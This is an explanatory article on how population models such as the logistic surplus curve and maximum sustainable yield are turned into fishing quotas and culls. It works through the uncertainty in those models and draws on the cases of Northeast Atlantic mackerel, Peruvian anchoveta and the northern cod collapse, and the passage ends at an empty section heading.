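# Ecological models as guides to culls and harvest quotas

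## How a population model becomes a quota

A population model is a set of equations for how the number of animals in an area changes through births, growth and deaths. Governments use such models to set the yearly catch of mackerel, cod and many other fish, and to decide how many seals, badgers or wolves people may kill. A stock is a population, or part of one, that an authority manages as a unit. The quota, or total allowable catch, is the number or weight of animals that the authority lets people take from the stock in a season.

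The authority has to set a quota without knowing how many animals there are. Nobody can count all the fish in a sea, and badgers and wolves are not much easier to count. The authority also doesn't know how the survivors will respond. They may breed more because each has more to eat, or a bad spring may kill most of the young regardless of the quota. A model estimates both the number of animals and how they will respond, and the quota can be no better than those estimates.

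### The surplus and its maximum

An unhunted population grows until crowding makes food and space scarce. Births then fall, deaths rise, and growth stops at a size that ecologists call the carrying capacity, K. If hunters thin the population, the survivors have more food and space, and births exceed deaths again. This link between crowding and the rates of birth, growth and death is called density dependence, and all lasting harvests rely on it. A thinned population's yearly growth is its surplus production, the amount people can take each year while keeping the population the same size.

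The simplest formula for the surplus comes from the logistic model of growth:

surplus = rN(1 − N/K)

Here N is the size of the stock and r is its yearly growth rate when it is too small for crowding to matter. The bracket is close to 1 when N is small and falls to zero when N reaches K. For an invented stock with r = 0.4 and K = 100, in any unit, the surplus is 3.6 at a stock of 10, 7.5 at 25, 10 at 50, 7.5 at 75, and zero at 100. The surplus peaks at 50 because smaller stocks have fewer parents and larger ones are more crowded.

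The formula multiplies out to rN − rN²/K. The slope of this curve is r − 2rN/K, which is zero at N = K/2 and negative beyond it, so the peak is at K/2. The surplus there is r × K/2 × 1/2, or rK/4. For the invented stock, that is a yield of 10 at a stock of 50. This is the maximum sustainable yield (MSY), the largest surplus that a stock can give year after year according to the model. Memarzadeh and Boettiger (2018), in *Resolving the measurement uncertainty paradox in ecological management*, credit the result to Gordon and Schaefer, who reached it independently in 1954. Dividing the yield by the stock gives a harvest rate of r/2, here 20% a year. The difference between a rate and a fixed amount matters because a fixed catch of 10 exceeds the surplus as soon as the stock falls below 50.

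### From survey to catch

Memarzadeh and Boettiger compare a model to the rules of chess, which do not tell a player how to win. Several more steps lie between fitting a model and catching fish. Northeast Atlantic mackerel is a good example, partly because the last steps have gone badly. The International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES), an intergovernmental scientific body, advises on the catch. Its *Mackerel (Scomber scombrus) in subareas 1-8 and 14* (2025) sets out all the steps for the 2026 season.

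The first step is a stock assessment, which estimates the stock's past and present size and the rate at which fish die. For mackerel, it uses catch records, an egg survey every three years, a yearly survey at sea, and the recovery of tagged fish. ICES uses SAM, a statistical model that follows each age group from year to year. In September 2025 it estimated the spawning biomass (the total weight of mature fish) at 2.74 million tonnes.

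That figure means little without reference points, the stock sizes or harvest rates at which management changes. For mackerel the limit is 3.07 million tonnes, the lowest spawning biomass that has produced good numbers of young fish in the past. The trigger is higher, at 4.12 million tonnes. The target for fishing mortality, the rate at which fishing kills fish, is 0.191, which would remove about 17% of the fish in a year if nothing else killed them. All of these values are temporary, and ICES's *Introduction to the advice on fishing opportunities 2022* treats MSY reference points as generally valid for no more than five to ten years.

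A harvest control rule then joins the estimate to the reference points by a formula that managers or their advisers fix in advance. It may take a constant share of the stock, or take only what exceeds a set escapement, the amount left alive after the harvest. With the invented stock at 40, a 20% rule allows a catch of 8, and a rule that leaves 50 alive allows nothing. The mackerel rule depends on where the stock lies. Below the trigger, the target rate shrinks in proportion to the stock. Below the limit, ICES looked for the catch that would give the stock an even chance of being back above it in 2027. Its forecasts show how much the choice of rule matters:

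| Basis for the 2026 catch | Fishing mortality | Catch (tonnes) | Chance of being below the limit in 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fishing | 0 | 0 | 39% |
| Even chance of reaching the limit | 0.072 | 174,357 | 50% |
| Target rate, reduced in proportion | 0.127 | 299,010 | 57% |
| Full target rate | 0.191 | 435,390 | 65% |
| Same catch as in 2025 | 0.36 | 755,143 | 79% |

ICES advised a catch of 174,357 tonnes, 70% less than a year earlier. This figure depended heavily on the forecast. Fish aged two and three made up more than 40% of the spawning biomass expected in 2027, and ICES had to assume their numbers.

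Managers may set quotas below or above the scientific advice. In many US fisheries, as Memarzadeh and Boettiger describe, they reduce the overfishing limit to a lower "allowable biological catch" to allow for uncertainty in the assessment, and may reduce it again to a total allowable catch to allow for uncertainty about what boats land. For North Atlantic mackerel, the combined quotas have exceeded the advice. *North Atlantic Mackerel Catch Advice More Than Doubles* (Jonassen, 2026) lists Iceland, the Faroe Islands, Norway, the United Kingdom, Greenland and the European Union as claimants. They have struggled to agree on shares, and each has set its own quota. In 2024 ICES advised a catch of at most 739,386 tonnes, but the declared quotas came to 990,582 tonnes and boats caught 897,701. Since 2010 catches have been 39% above the advice on average.

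In September 2026 the estimate of spawning biomass rose to 3.2 million tonnes, just above the limit, and ICES advised a catch of 352,938 tonnes for 2027, about double its previous figure. The Norwegian marine research institute, Havforskningsinstituttet, expected a catch of around 400,000 tonnes in 2026, according to its *Kvoteråd for pelagiske arter 2027* (2026). That was more than twice what ICES had advised for 2026, though only about half the previous year's catch. Some headlines therefore reported the 2027 advice as a doubling, while Lecourrier.vn's *Maquereau : les scientifiques recommandent une baisse des captures de 11%* (2026) reported it as a cut from the expected catch.

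Ian Gatt, who chairs a Scottish industry group, said the improvement vindicated the states' decision on the 2026 quota (Strong, 2026, *Industry welcomes mackerel stock increase*). One good year is weak evidence for that. The Norwegian institute's mackerel scientist, Are Salthaug, attributed the improvement to both the smaller catch and a decent number of two-year-olds entering the stock, and estimated a 33% risk that the stock will fall below the limit in 2028 even if the states follow the new advice.

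### When the aim is fewer animals

Planning a cull involves much the same steps, but the goal is different. A harvester wants to take the surplus and keep the stock producing it. The manager of a cull wants fewer animals, or wants to benefit something else, such as livestock, a rare bird or another fishery. The surplus is an obstacle to this manager, because holding the invented stock at 20 means killing the 6.4 animals it adds every year, indefinitely. The more serious error also differs. In a fishery it is overestimating the stock, which leads to overfishing. In a cull it is underestimating the population, which can lead to killing so few animals that the survivors' breeding replaces them.

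When a cull is meant to benefit another species or control a disease, the number killed does not measure success, and the manager needs a second model to predict how that species or disease will respond. The goal can also change. In *The Development of Scientific Advice with Incomplete Information*, Hilborn and Peterman report a colleague's account of the Snake River sockeye salmon in the United States. The local authority once poisoned some of the lakes where the young sockeye grew, to promote sport fishing for another species. Within a few decades, the sockeye was on the endangered list and managers were spending heavily to bring it back.

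### How an error travels

Suppose a rule sets the quota at 20% of the estimated stock, and the assessment estimates 1,000 tonnes when the actual stock is only 700. The quota is then 200 tonnes. If boats catch all of it, they harvest about 29% of the actual stock, while the official record shows 20%.

The harm depends on the surplus. With r = 0.4 and K = 2,000 tonnes, a stock of 700 tonnes grows by 182 tonnes in a year, so a catch of 200 tonnes leaves it 18 tonnes smaller. With a correct estimate, the quota would have been 140 tonnes and the stock would have grown by 42 tonnes. If the error came from chance in a single survey, the next survey may correct it. If every assessment overstates the stock by the same proportion, the actual harvest rate stays at 29% and the stock settles at about 570 tonnes, well below the 1,000 tonnes at which it would be most productive. The decline stops there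 because the quota shrinks along with the estimate.

Rules with triggers react more sharply because the harvest rate changes with the estimate. The mackerel estimate rose by about 17% between the two rounds of advice, and the advised catch rose by 102%. An error of that size near the limit would have changed the advice just as much. The Pelagic Advisory Council (PelAC), which brings together the fishing industry and other interest groups to advise the EU, describes a more severe case in its *Herring Fishing Opportunities advice* (2026). A biomass index for herring west of Scotland fell by 87%, to below its trigger, and the rule cut the advised catch by 98%, to 24 tonnes for 2027. The response is deliberately steep to protect a stock that really has shrunk, but it also means that a poor survey can nearly close a fishery.

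### Five kinds of uncertainty

Hilborn and Peterman list seven sources of uncertainty, including future prices and future changes in management objectives. Five kinds are enough to follow the steps from collecting data to killing animals.

Natural variation is the year-to-year change in births and deaths that would remain even if the model were right and the count exact. In Peru, assessments put the sustainable catch of anchoveta, a small anchovy, at 7 to 10 million tonnes a year. The fishery shrank dramatically in the early 1970s, partly because of that advice, according to Hilborn and Peterman. Scientists later recognised that the abundance and survival of such fish vary widely from year to year, so a single best-fitting curve was the wrong basis for a decision.

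Measurement error is error in the data. Many assessments have used the catch per day or per haul as a sign of abundance, but Hilborn and Peterman warn that improving technology strongly biases this measure. If boats become 5% more effective each year, a stock can halve in fourteen years while the catch per day hardly changes. Collecting data on more days does not remove the bias, because it affects every day's catch.

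Parameter error is a wrong value for a number inside the model. Natural mortality, the rate at which fish die from causes other than fishing, is usually the suspected parameter because it is so hard to measure. The higher the assumed natural mortality, the more fish must have been alive to supply the recorded catch. When ICES revised its assumption for mackerel in 2025, the estimated stock rose and the estimated fishing mortality fell. The reference point for biomass also rose and the one for fishing mortality fell, so the larger estimate did not by itself mean a healthier stock.

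Structural uncertainty is doubt about the form of the model itself. In *Horse mackerel (Trachurus trachurus) in Subarea 8* (2023), ICES advised no catch from the western stock in 2024. The next edition allowed 75,545 tonnes for 2025, after ICES had revised the assessment. According to PelAC's *Fishing Opportunities 2026* (2025), the old model put the stock below its biomass limit and the new one put it around its biomass trigger. The change can't be attributed to the model's form alone, because the same revision introduced new reference points, as recorded in ICES's *Working Group on Widely Distributed Stocks (WGWIDE)*.

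Finally, the actual kill can differ from the quota. In 2002, when mackerel still had an official total allowable catch, the limit was 683,000 tonnes, but ICES estimates that boats killed 771,588 tonnes, including nearly 24,000 thrown back dead or dying. The official total left out some international waters, which may explain part of the difference. Unrecorded kills also make the next assessment less reliable. ICES gives very little weight to mackerel catch figures from before 2000 because it suspects considerable underreporting.

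### What the error bars leave out

A stock assessment usually comes with a margin of error. This seldom covers all the uncertainty, though managers may assume it does. The statistical methods behind it assume that the model's equations are right and estimate only how far the parameters could vary and still fit the data. Hilborn and Peterman noted in the 1990s that most assessments use a single model, so managers never learn how different the result might have been under another.

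Scott, Jardim and colleagues (2016), in *An Applied Framework for Incorporating Multiple Sources of Uncertainty*, measured how much estimates for hake off Spain and Portugal depend on the choice of model and the assumed natural mortality. They combined 18 versions of an assessment model with two assumptions about natural mortality, discarded 10 of the 36 combinations as unstable, and fitted the other 26 to the same catches and surveys. Their estimates of fishing mortality in the final year ranged from 0.04 to 1.95. If no fish died naturally, boats would take 4% of the fish in a year at the lowest rate and 86% at the highest. The team did not tune each version to its best fit, so a working group would probably have rejected some of them, but even half that range would be much wider than an ordinary margin of error.

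Safety margins also depend on the model. The mackerel trigger is the limit multiplied by exp(1.65σ), where σ, the assessment's error on a logarithmic scale, is 0.179. The trigger is therefore 34% above the limit. If the model is sound, a stock estimated to be at the trigger has about a 95% chance of truly exceeding the limit.

Agencies have practical reasons for staying with one model. *Empirical validation of integrated stock assessment models to ensuring risk equivalence* points to the computing that fuller methods demand and the short time assessment groups have. There is also no agreed way to weight rival models. When Scott and colleagues tried a standard statistical criterion, it put nearly all the weight on one version. They used simple averaging instead, which works only for models that share the same data and the same assumptions about error. It gave a median fishing mortality of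 1.2, with a 90% range from 0.32 to 2.36, which means that boats take somewhere between a quarter and nine tenths of the fish each year. Scott and colleagues still consider such results useful for advice, but a minister who has to sign a quota may well prefer a single model.

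## Why taking the maximum sustainable yield is risky

A minister who accepts a single model must still decide how the catch should change as the stock changes. The authority can let boats take the same weight every year (a fixed quota), the same share of the stock (a fixed proportion), or only the amount above a set stock size (a fixed escapement). For the invented stock with r = 0.4 and K = 100, a quota of 10, a proportion of 20% and an escapement of 50 can all give the maximum sustainable yield of 10 from a stock of 50. The results match only if the model is exactly right and every year is average.

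### How a fixed quota creates a tipping point

A quota of 8 looks cautious for this stock, since it is a fifth below the maximum. The stock holds steady where its surplus equals the catch:

0.4N(1 − N/100) = 8

This rearranges to N² − 100N + 2,000 = 0, whose solutions are about 72 and 28. Between them the surplus is larger than 8, so the stock grows towards 72. Above 72, crowding cuts the surplus to less than 8, and the stock shrinks back. Below 28 the surplus is also less than 8, but here each catch leaves fewer parents, which produce an even smaller surplus the next year. If the stock falls below this tipping point of 28, the quota that was safe at 72 will wipe it out unless the authority cuts the quota. An unharvested logistic stock has no tipping point and recovers from any size above zero.

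A larger quota brings the steady size and the tipping point closer together. At a quota of 9.9, 99% of the maximum, the steady size is 55 and the tipping point is 45. At 10 they merge at 50, and any loss starts a decline. A larger quota also slows recovery. With a quota of 8, the stock recovers about 18% of a small shortfall in a year, but with a quota of 9.9 it recovers only 4%.

### The same mistake under three rules

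Suppose the scientists have overestimated the growth rate, and r is really 0.36. The largest surplus the stock can produce is then 9, so a quota of 10 exceeds the surplus at every stock size. The table shows where the stock settles if it starts at 50 and the authority never revises its rule.

| Rule | True r = 0.4 | True r = 0.36 | True r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quota of 10 | stock 50, catch 10 | collapse | collapse |
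| Quota of 8 | stock 72, catch 8 | stock 67, catch 8 | collapse |
| 20% a year | stock 50, catch 10 | stock 44, catch 8.9 | stock 33, catch 6.7 |
| Escapement of 50 | stock 50, catch 10 | stock 50, catch 9 | stock 50, catch 7.5 |

The collapse under the quota of 10 is slow at first. With r at 0.36, the stock falls from 50 to 49 in the first year, to 45 after five years and to 39 after ten. A loss of 2% a year is much too small for most surveys to detect. But a catch of 10 is 20% of a stock of 50, 26% of a stock of 39 and half of a stock of 20. The harvest rate therefore keeps climbing as the surplus shrinks, and boats take the last fish in the 22nd year.

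Under the 20% rule, the catch shrinks as the stock falls, and it shrinks faster than the surplus until the two match. If h is the share of the stock that boats take, the stock settles at K(1 − h/r), which reaches zero only when h is as large as r. A 20% harvest would therefore eliminate the stock only if the true growth rate were as low as 0.2, half the estimate, whereas a quota set at the maximum eliminates it after any overestimate of r.

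An escapement of 50 does even better, because when growth falls short, the catch falls by the same amount. But it is more sensitive to errors in the count. If the stock has grown from 50 to 60 and a survey overstates it by 15%, as 69, the rule allows a catch of 19 instead of 10 and leaves 41 instead of 50. Under a fixed proportion, the same survey raises the catch by only 15%.

Memarzadeh and Boettiger simulated this weakness in a logistic stock with random growth. A fixed escapement produced the most valuable catches over time when counts were exact, in line with a 1979 proof by William Reed. When counts had a measurement error of 15%, its catches were worth less than those from a more cautious fixed proportion, set at 80% of the MSY rate. They cite an average error of about 36% in real assessments. A fixed quota appeals despite the tipping point partly because it needs no yearly count and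 gives factories a steady supply.

### Bad years and lonely survivors

Random variation makes the maximum harder to sustain even when the model's average growth rate is right. A stock that spends half its years at 30 and half at 70 has an average size of 50, but its surplus is 8.4 at both sizes. A quota of 10 is correct for a stock that stays at 50 but too high for this one. The surplus curve falls on both sides of its peak, so any movement away from the peak reduces the yield.

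Harvesting also slows a stock's recovery from a bad year. An unharvested stock with r = 0.4 makes up about 40% of a small shortfall in a year, and a 20% harvest halves that. The stock is then more likely to still be depleted when the next bad year comes. Beddington and May showed in 1977 that catches from a logistic stock in a random environment become more variable as harvesting intensifies. Hilker and Liz (2020) call this result classical in *Threshold harvesting as a conservation or exploitation strategy in population management*.

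In the 1990s the population biologists Russell Lande, Steinar Engen and Bernt-Erik Sæther looked for the harvest rule that best combines a high yield with a low risk of extinction. For a wide class of populations, they found that the best rule was a threshold, another name for a fixed escapement. Where the count is uncertain, they recommended taking only a fraction of the excess above the threshold. In the example above, taking half the excess would reduce the catch based on the mistaken survey of 69 from 19 to 9.5.

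Hilker and Liz tested the rules on simulated populations over 100 generations, with 10,000 runs for each intensity of harvest. Their middle level of environmental variation was the average for 154 fish stocks. Under fixed quotas, practically every population died out. Under a fixed proportion, almost all died out at the highest level of variation. Thresholds carried a lower risk, and in the most variable environments they also gave more regular harvests, because more populations survived to be harvested. The ranking of the rules deserves more trust than the death rates, because the simulated populations had a carrying capacity of only 60 animals and went through violent booms and crashes even without harvest, and the simulated managers knew population sizes exactly.

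The logistic model is also optimistic about small populations, since it gives them their fastest growth per head. In reality, scattered survivors may fail to find mates or to defend themselves as a group. Ecologists call the resulting drop in growth per head at low numbers the Allee effect. A strong Allee effect means that below some size A, deaths exceed births even with no harvest. A simple way to add it is to multiply the logistic surplus by (1 − A/N), which gives

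surplus = r(N − A)(1 − N/K)

With A = 10, the surplus of the invented stock is 3.2 instead of 3.6 at a size of 90, and 7.2 instead of 8.4 at 70. Noisy data from a large stock could easily hide such differences. At a size of 20, however, the surplus is only half what the logistic model predicts, and the maximum surplus falls to 8.1. Under the cautious quota of 8, the stock now has a steady size of 60 and a tipping point of 50. The 20% rule, which was sustainable despite a large error in r, now removes more than the surplus at every size and destroys the stock. A 15% harvest is sustainable, but it too has a tipping point, at about 19. An escapement of 50 gives a catch of 8 and keeps the stock at 50.

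Hilker and Liz found the same order in a different model, in which animals had trouble finding mates. They raised the harvest step by step until the population collapsed. Just before the collapse, the population was at 50% of carrying capacity under a fixed quota, 32% under a fixed proportion and 5% under a threshold. A manager using a fixed quota would therefore have had no warning that the population was about to collapse.

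### The Peruvian anchoveta

Peru's anchoveta fishery was one of the most closely studied in the world when the stock collapsed in 1972. Clark's *The Lessons of the Peruvian Anchoveta Fishery* is the best early account. Cold, nutrient-rich water rises along the Peruvian coast and feeds enormous shoals of anchoveta, which factories grind into fish meal. The catch doubled every year, from 100,000 tonnes in 1955 to 3.3 million in 1960. Peru then set up a marine institute, now called IMARPE, to study the stock with help from the United Nations.

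Several scientists fitted surplus production curves to the records of catch and fishing effort, and estimated the maximum sustainable yield at around 10 million tonnes a year. This total included the anchoveta eaten by seabirds. In 1965 El Niño, a periodic warming of the sea that shuts off the cold water, killed about three quarters of the birds. Later studies concluded that the fishery could take 10 million tonnes by itself, and the government raised the quota in 1968. *Stock Assessment of the Peruvian Anchovy (Engraulis ringens)* (Boerema and Gulland, 1973) gave a range of 8 to 10 million tonnes under average conditions, with the higher values applying when birds were few.

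The quota therefore allowed the fleet to catch nearly the whole estimated maximum. FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, reported catches of 10.3 million tonnes in 1968, 9.0 million in 1969, 12.3 million in 1970 and 10.3 million in 1971. Actual catches were higher, because pumps crushed many small fish before anyone weighed them, and factories often under-reported the rest. Even so, Clark wrote, the fishery looked like a model of successful management at the end of 1971, at least in biological terms.

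Early in 1972 it became clear that almost no young fish were joining the stock. A severe El Niño then crowded the adults against the coast. Their belt of cold water is about 100 kilometres wide in most summers, but it narrows to between 20 and 40 in a weak year and disappears along much of the coast in a severe El Niño. By mid-1972 only a small part of the stock seemed to be left. Catches fell to 4.4 million tonnes in 1972 and 1.5 million in 1973, and were still only 0.6 million in 1980.

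El Niño cannot be the only cause, because the young fish had failed to appear before it began. Plankton surveys had also found fewer and fewer anchoveta eggs between 1965 and 1971, though Clark had little confidence in these surveys. No one reported masses of dead fish, either. Heavy fishing is a more obvious cause of the final drop. When the season reopened in March 1972, the institute had already noticed that the young fish were missing and advised the government to keep the fishery closed, but the government let boats fish until June.

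The size of the industry helps explain that decision. The government had been unwilling to give each firm its own quota, according to NC State University's *Peruvian Management*, a summary of the fishery's history. One quota covered the whole fleet, so companies competed for shares of it by buying more boats and building more factories. By 1971 the industry was using only about half its capacity, and a long closure would have left even more of it idle.

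The model treated the stock's productivity as constant apart from the effect of crowding. Clark, however, thought that natural deaths had fallen almost to zero after 1965 and that reproduction could change just as abruptly. He even considered whether boats had caught too few fish in 1971, leaving so many adults that they starved when the plankton disappeared, but his data could not settle the question. The strongest criticism of the model is that, in the years before the collapse, it justified a catch at the top of the curve, with no margin in case the curve itself changed. This criticism doesn't apply to the months of fishing against the institute's advice. The model's defenders can also point out that quotas based on it kept catches from growing even faster, and that the scientists gave the right advice in March 1972.

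Gulland and Boerema conceded in *Scientific Advice on Catch Levels* that a single sustainable yield is not an adequate guide when the biology is complex. One alternative they proposed was the replacement yield, the catch that would keep the stock at its present size. For the invented logistic stock, the replacement yield at a size of 30 is 8.4, so a manager who wants the stock to recover must take less than that.

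### From target to limit

The Canadian fisheries biologist Peter Larkin attacked the concept of maximum sustainable yield in a 1976 lecture to the American Fisheries Society, published as Larkin (1977), *An Epitaph for the Concept of Maximum Sustained Yield*. He objected that fishing at the maximum leaves a stock vulnerable to a few bad years, and that the largest catch is rarely the most profitable or the most useful to society. Species also eat one another and compete, so managers can't maximise the yield of all of them at once.

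Another of his objections concerns stocks that are mixtures. Suppose boats catch two salmon runs together, one with r = 0.6 and the other with r = 0.2. The average r is 0.4, which gives an MSY harvest rate of 20%. At that rate, the faster-growing run settles at two thirds of its carrying capacity and the slower one disappears, though the total catch may look healthy throughout.

More than forty years later, Pauly and Froese (2020), in *MSY needs no epitaph*, replied that managers had abused a sound concept. They trace the first abuse to 1949, when W. M. Chapman published a bell-shaped yield curve in a US State Department magazine with no theory behind it. The United States used the idea in international fishing negotiations. Schaefer supplied a proper theory in 1954, but later scientists changed the shape of the curve so that its peak could lie at 30–40% of carrying capacity instead of 50%,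 which made depleted stocks look healthier. Pauly and Froese agree with Larkin about mixtures. Managers of orange roughy, a deep-sea fish, calculated a single MSY for separate populations on different seamounts, and many of those populations collapsed.

Their main remedy is to treat MSY as a limit rather than a target. If a manager aims for the MSY stock size and achieves it on average, the stock still has a 50% chance of being below it. Pauly and Froese recommend keeping the stock at about 60% of carrying capacity, and higher for small fish such as anchovies that feed birds and larger fish. This reduces the catch only slightly. At a size of 60, the invented stock yields 9.6, or 96% of the maximum, at a harvest rate of 16% instead of 20%. If r is actually 0.36, both harvest rates produce a catch of 8.9, but the lower rate leaves a stock of 56 and the higher rate a stock of 44.

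This answers Larkin's point about risk and much of his point about profit, since boats spend less to catch almost as much. It answers the problem in Peru less well, because a limit calculated from past productivity becomes wrong when productivity changes. Pauly and Froese admit that the carrying capacity of many stocks has changed radically, and they suggest dividing the records into reasonably stable periods and assessing each separately. That helps once scientists have recognised the change, but the quota for the first bad year will still come from the old curve.

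MSY remained in international law after Larkin's epitaph. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea included it in 1982, and most regional fisheries bodies have adopted it, according to Tsikliras and Froese (2019). The UN Fish Stocks Agreement of 1995 moved towards treating it as a limit. The European Union's 2013 fisheries policy aims for stocks above the MSY level, and Australia aims for maximum economic yield, the most profitable catch, which normally requires a larger stock than MSY does. The United States also bases its overfishing limit on the MSY harvest rate.

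Managers do not apply these principles uniformly. Under the ICES rule for mackerel, the target is still the MSY harvest rate when the stock is above its trigger level. Fixed escapement is rare in the United States outside salmon fisheries, where, as Memarzadeh and Boettiger note, counts may be more precise.

Peru now combines the two approaches for anchoveta. IMARPE (2021) still used MSY reference points, but the law also requires at least 5 million tonnes of spawning fish, according to Oceana (2016), a conservation group. This is in effect an escapement rule. A survey in October 2015 found only 2 million tonnes of reproductive-age fish in the northern stock.

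In 2026, another warm year, the government allowed 1.91 million tonnes for the first season, according to Semana Económica's *Resultados para Pesca*, but warm water drove the fish deeper and raised the share of juveniles. By October the biomass measured by sonar had fallen 28% since the summer, and 79% of the fish were juveniles. This time the ministry refused to open the second season, according to Gestión's *Produce descarta segunda temporada de pesca de anchoveta* (2026). The industry association warned that the fleet would be idle until 2027 and asked for help to protect jobs.

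## Northern cod: a stock overestimated, closed and reopened

Peru's scientists misjudged how productive the anchoveta would remain, whereas the 1980s assessments of northern cod overestimated how many fish were alive at the time. This stock, off southern Labrador and eastern Newfoundland, had supported a fishery for about five centuries. European factory trawlers drove the catch up to 810,000 tonnes in 1968, but by 1978 it had fallen to 139,000. In 1977 Canada took control of the waters out to 200 nautical miles and set out to rebuild the stock. It closed the fishery in 1992 and reopened it in 2024, after revising both the assessment model and the limit below which the stock is considered seriously harmed.

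### Counting the living from the dead

The main method of the 1980s was virtual population analysis (VPA), which works out how many fish must once have been alive to supply the catches that boats later landed. It follows a cohort, all the fish born in one year, backwards through time. Suppose that 80 million fish of an invented cohort are alive at age 7, and that a fifth of the fish that escape the nets die naturally each year. Then 100 million must have escaped at age 6. Boats caught 40 million that year, so 140 million were alive at its start. In general:

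number alive this year = (number alive next year / 0.8) + this year's catch

The calculation needs a starting number, which the catches do not provide. A catch of 20 million seven-year-old fish could be a quarter of the fish alive at that age or half of them.

| Age | Catch (millions) | Alive if boats took 25% at age 7 | Alive if boats took 50% at age 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 (latest year) | 20 | 80 | 40 |
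| 6 | 40 | 140 | 90 |
| 5 | 60 | 235 | 173 |
| 4 | 60 | 354 | 276 |

The second guess halves the cohort's estimated size at age 7 but reduces it by only 22% at age 4, because recorded catches account for more of the total further back in time. VPA therefore reconstructs past stock sizes well but estimates the current size, on which a quota depends, poorly.

Scientists dealt with this by tuning, which meant choosing the latest numbers so that the reconstructed stock rose and fell with other signs of abundance. For northern cod, the two signs were research vessels' trawl surveys and commercial trawlers' catch rates.

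### Why trawlers kept catching

Tuning a stock estimate to catch rates works if catch rates fall in proportion to the stock. But cod gather in dense shoals to spawn, and trawlers look for the shoals. Suppose a stock has 100 equal shoals. On a 100-hour trip, a trawler spends 5 hours finding one and then catches 10 tonnes an hour, so it brings home 950 tonnes. When only 50 shoals are left, the search takes 10 hours and the catch is 900 tonnes. With 20 left, the search takes 25 hours and the catch is 750 tonnes. The stock has shrunk by 80%, but the catch per trip has fallen by only 21%. A scientist who assumed that the catch fell in proportion to the stock would think 79 shoals were left, almost four times the true number.

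Fisheries scientists call this hyperstability. They often describe it with the formula

catch rate = qN^b

where N is the size of the stock and q is a constant. If b is 1, the catch rate is proportional to the stock. If b is 0.5, a stock can lose three quarters of its fish while the catch rate only halves. Better fish-finding equipment hides the decline further by shortening the search.

Inshore crews fished with traps and gillnets, which stay in place and catch whatever swims in. *The Northern Cod Crisis* (Emery 1992), a background paper for Canada's Parliament, reports that their catch fell from 113,000 tonnes in 1982 to 72,000 in 1986, while the offshore catch rose from 117,000 to 179,000. Jake Rice, a former chief scientist at the federal fisheries department, told Sustainable Fisheries UW, a University of Washington website, that the first warnings came in the assessments of 1985 and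 1986, when the trends were worsening and nobody could explain why.

The inshore catch was also an unreliable sign of the stock's decline. It was back up to 113,000 tonnes in 1990, even though the stock was shrinking fast. About 20,000 tonnes of that came from a new gillnet fishery on offshore grounds.

### From 135,000 tonnes to a closed fishery

From 1984 Canada's target harvest rate was F0.1, the rate at which a small increase in fishing adds only a tenth as much catch as the same increase would in an unfished stock. For northern cod this meant a fishing mortality of about 0.2, or landing about 16% of the exploitable biomass each year. Emery describes a widespread belief that boats were keeping to this target. In June 1992 the Northwest Atlantic Fisheries Organization (NAFO), an intergovernmental body, estimated the actual rates. The table combines quotas and catches with the estimates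 in NAFO's *Report of the Special Meeting Scientific Council* (1992). Weights are in thousands of tonnes, and fishing mortality is for cod aged seven to nine.

| Year | Quota | Catch | Spawning biomass, as estimated in 1992 | Fishing mortality, as estimated in 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | 135 | 139 | – | – |
| 1980 | 180 | 176 | – | – |
| 1982 | 230 | 230 | – | – |
| 1984 | 266 | 232 | – | – |
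| 1985 | 266 | 231 | 303 | 0.55 |
| 1986 | 266 | 252 | 290 | 0.52 |
| 1987 | 256 | 235 | 299 | 0.56 |
| 1988 | 266 | 269 | 332 | 0.72 |
| 1989 | 235 | 253 | 299 | 0.91 |
| 1990 | 199 | 219 | 181 | 0.96 |
| 1991 | 190 | 150 | 110 | 0.68 |
| 1992 | 120 | closed in July | – | – |

A fishing mortality of 0.55 is nearly three times the target and would remove 42% of these fish in a year if nothing else killed them. NAFO also tried a second tuning method, which gave an even worse result for 1991, with a spawning biomass of 72,000 tonnes and a fishing mortality of 1.4.

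In 1982 a federal task force projected that Canada's quota would reach 400,000 tonnes by 1987. Investors had already borrowed heavily to buy boats and build processing plants.

In January 1989, federal scientists lowered their estimate of the stock to about two thirds of the earlier figure. Using new statistical methods and more years of data, they had found that they were underestimating fishing mortality. They advised a quota of 125,000 tonnes. The minister set 235,000, a level meant to "minimize job losses and maintain the stock close to its present size". He also appointed a review panel under Leslie Harris.

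The panel's report, Harris (1990), *Independent Review of the State of the Northern Cod Stock*, called for an immediate cut in fishing mortality to 0.30 or less, and then to 0.20. The government accepted most of its 29 recommendations. An official summary, Dunne (1990), *Report of the Implementation Task Force on Northern Cod*, lists only two exceptions, but Emery adds a third, a further cut to the 1990 quota. Scientists had again recommended 125,000 tonnes, but that quota was 199,000, according to Oceans North's *Will Northern Cod’s Past Also Be Its Future?* (2019). Over the two years, catches exceeded the advice by about 222,000 tonnes, twice the spawning biomass NAFO estimated for 1991. Foreign vessels fishing just outside Canada's zone took part of this excess.

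Assessment error explains the high quotas before 1989 much better than the later ones, though the corrected assessments were still too optimistic. U.S. GLOBEC's *Northern Cod*, from about 1990, put the biomass of cod aged three and over at about 800,000 tonnes in 1989 and projected growth if catches stayed near 200,000 tonnes. A minister who read that had some reason to think a gradual cut would be enough. Managers of Atlantic groundfish had also adopted a "50% rule" to reduce fishing to the target in stages. The rule failed, according to the *Report on the Status of Groundfish Stocks in the Canadian Northwest Atlantic*, and fishing mortality kept rising.

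In the 1991 survey, research vessels found about half as much cod as the year before. In February, the minister cut the 1992 quota to 120,000 tonnes. In June, NAFO's scientists suggested 50,000 tonnes, about half of which boats had already caught. The government closed the fishery on 2 July.

The fishery had supported about 31,000 jobs. *Tensions in the communication of science advice on fish and fisheries* (Hutchings, 2022) puts the job losses at 30,000 to 40,000, about a tenth of the province's working population. Many young people left, and the population eventually fell by about 10%, according to researchers writing in The Conversation.

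The closure was supposed to last two years. A graph in the minister's press release showed spawning biomass growing about tenfold by 1994. Hutchings, who joined the department that November, later heard that scientists at a meeting in Ottawa had severely criticised the projection, but that officials had told them the minister already had it in his briefing material. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *Assessment of Northern (2J3KL) Cod* (2006) found that the offshore survey index for 2003 to 2005 was still below 2% of its 1980s average.

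Long-term forecasts of the cod stock encouraged the industry to build for fish that never came, and yearly overestimates led to quotas that were too high. Cod can be fished down to the point where too few young replace the adults, even though they lay millions of eggs. The case for a lower harvest rate is strongest where the count is uncertain. Surveys that don't depend on commercial catch rates help, but they are expensive. An authority that can't afford accurate counts could instead close large areas to fishing, so that boats can reach only part of the stock, whatever its size.

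### Fishing or natural deaths?

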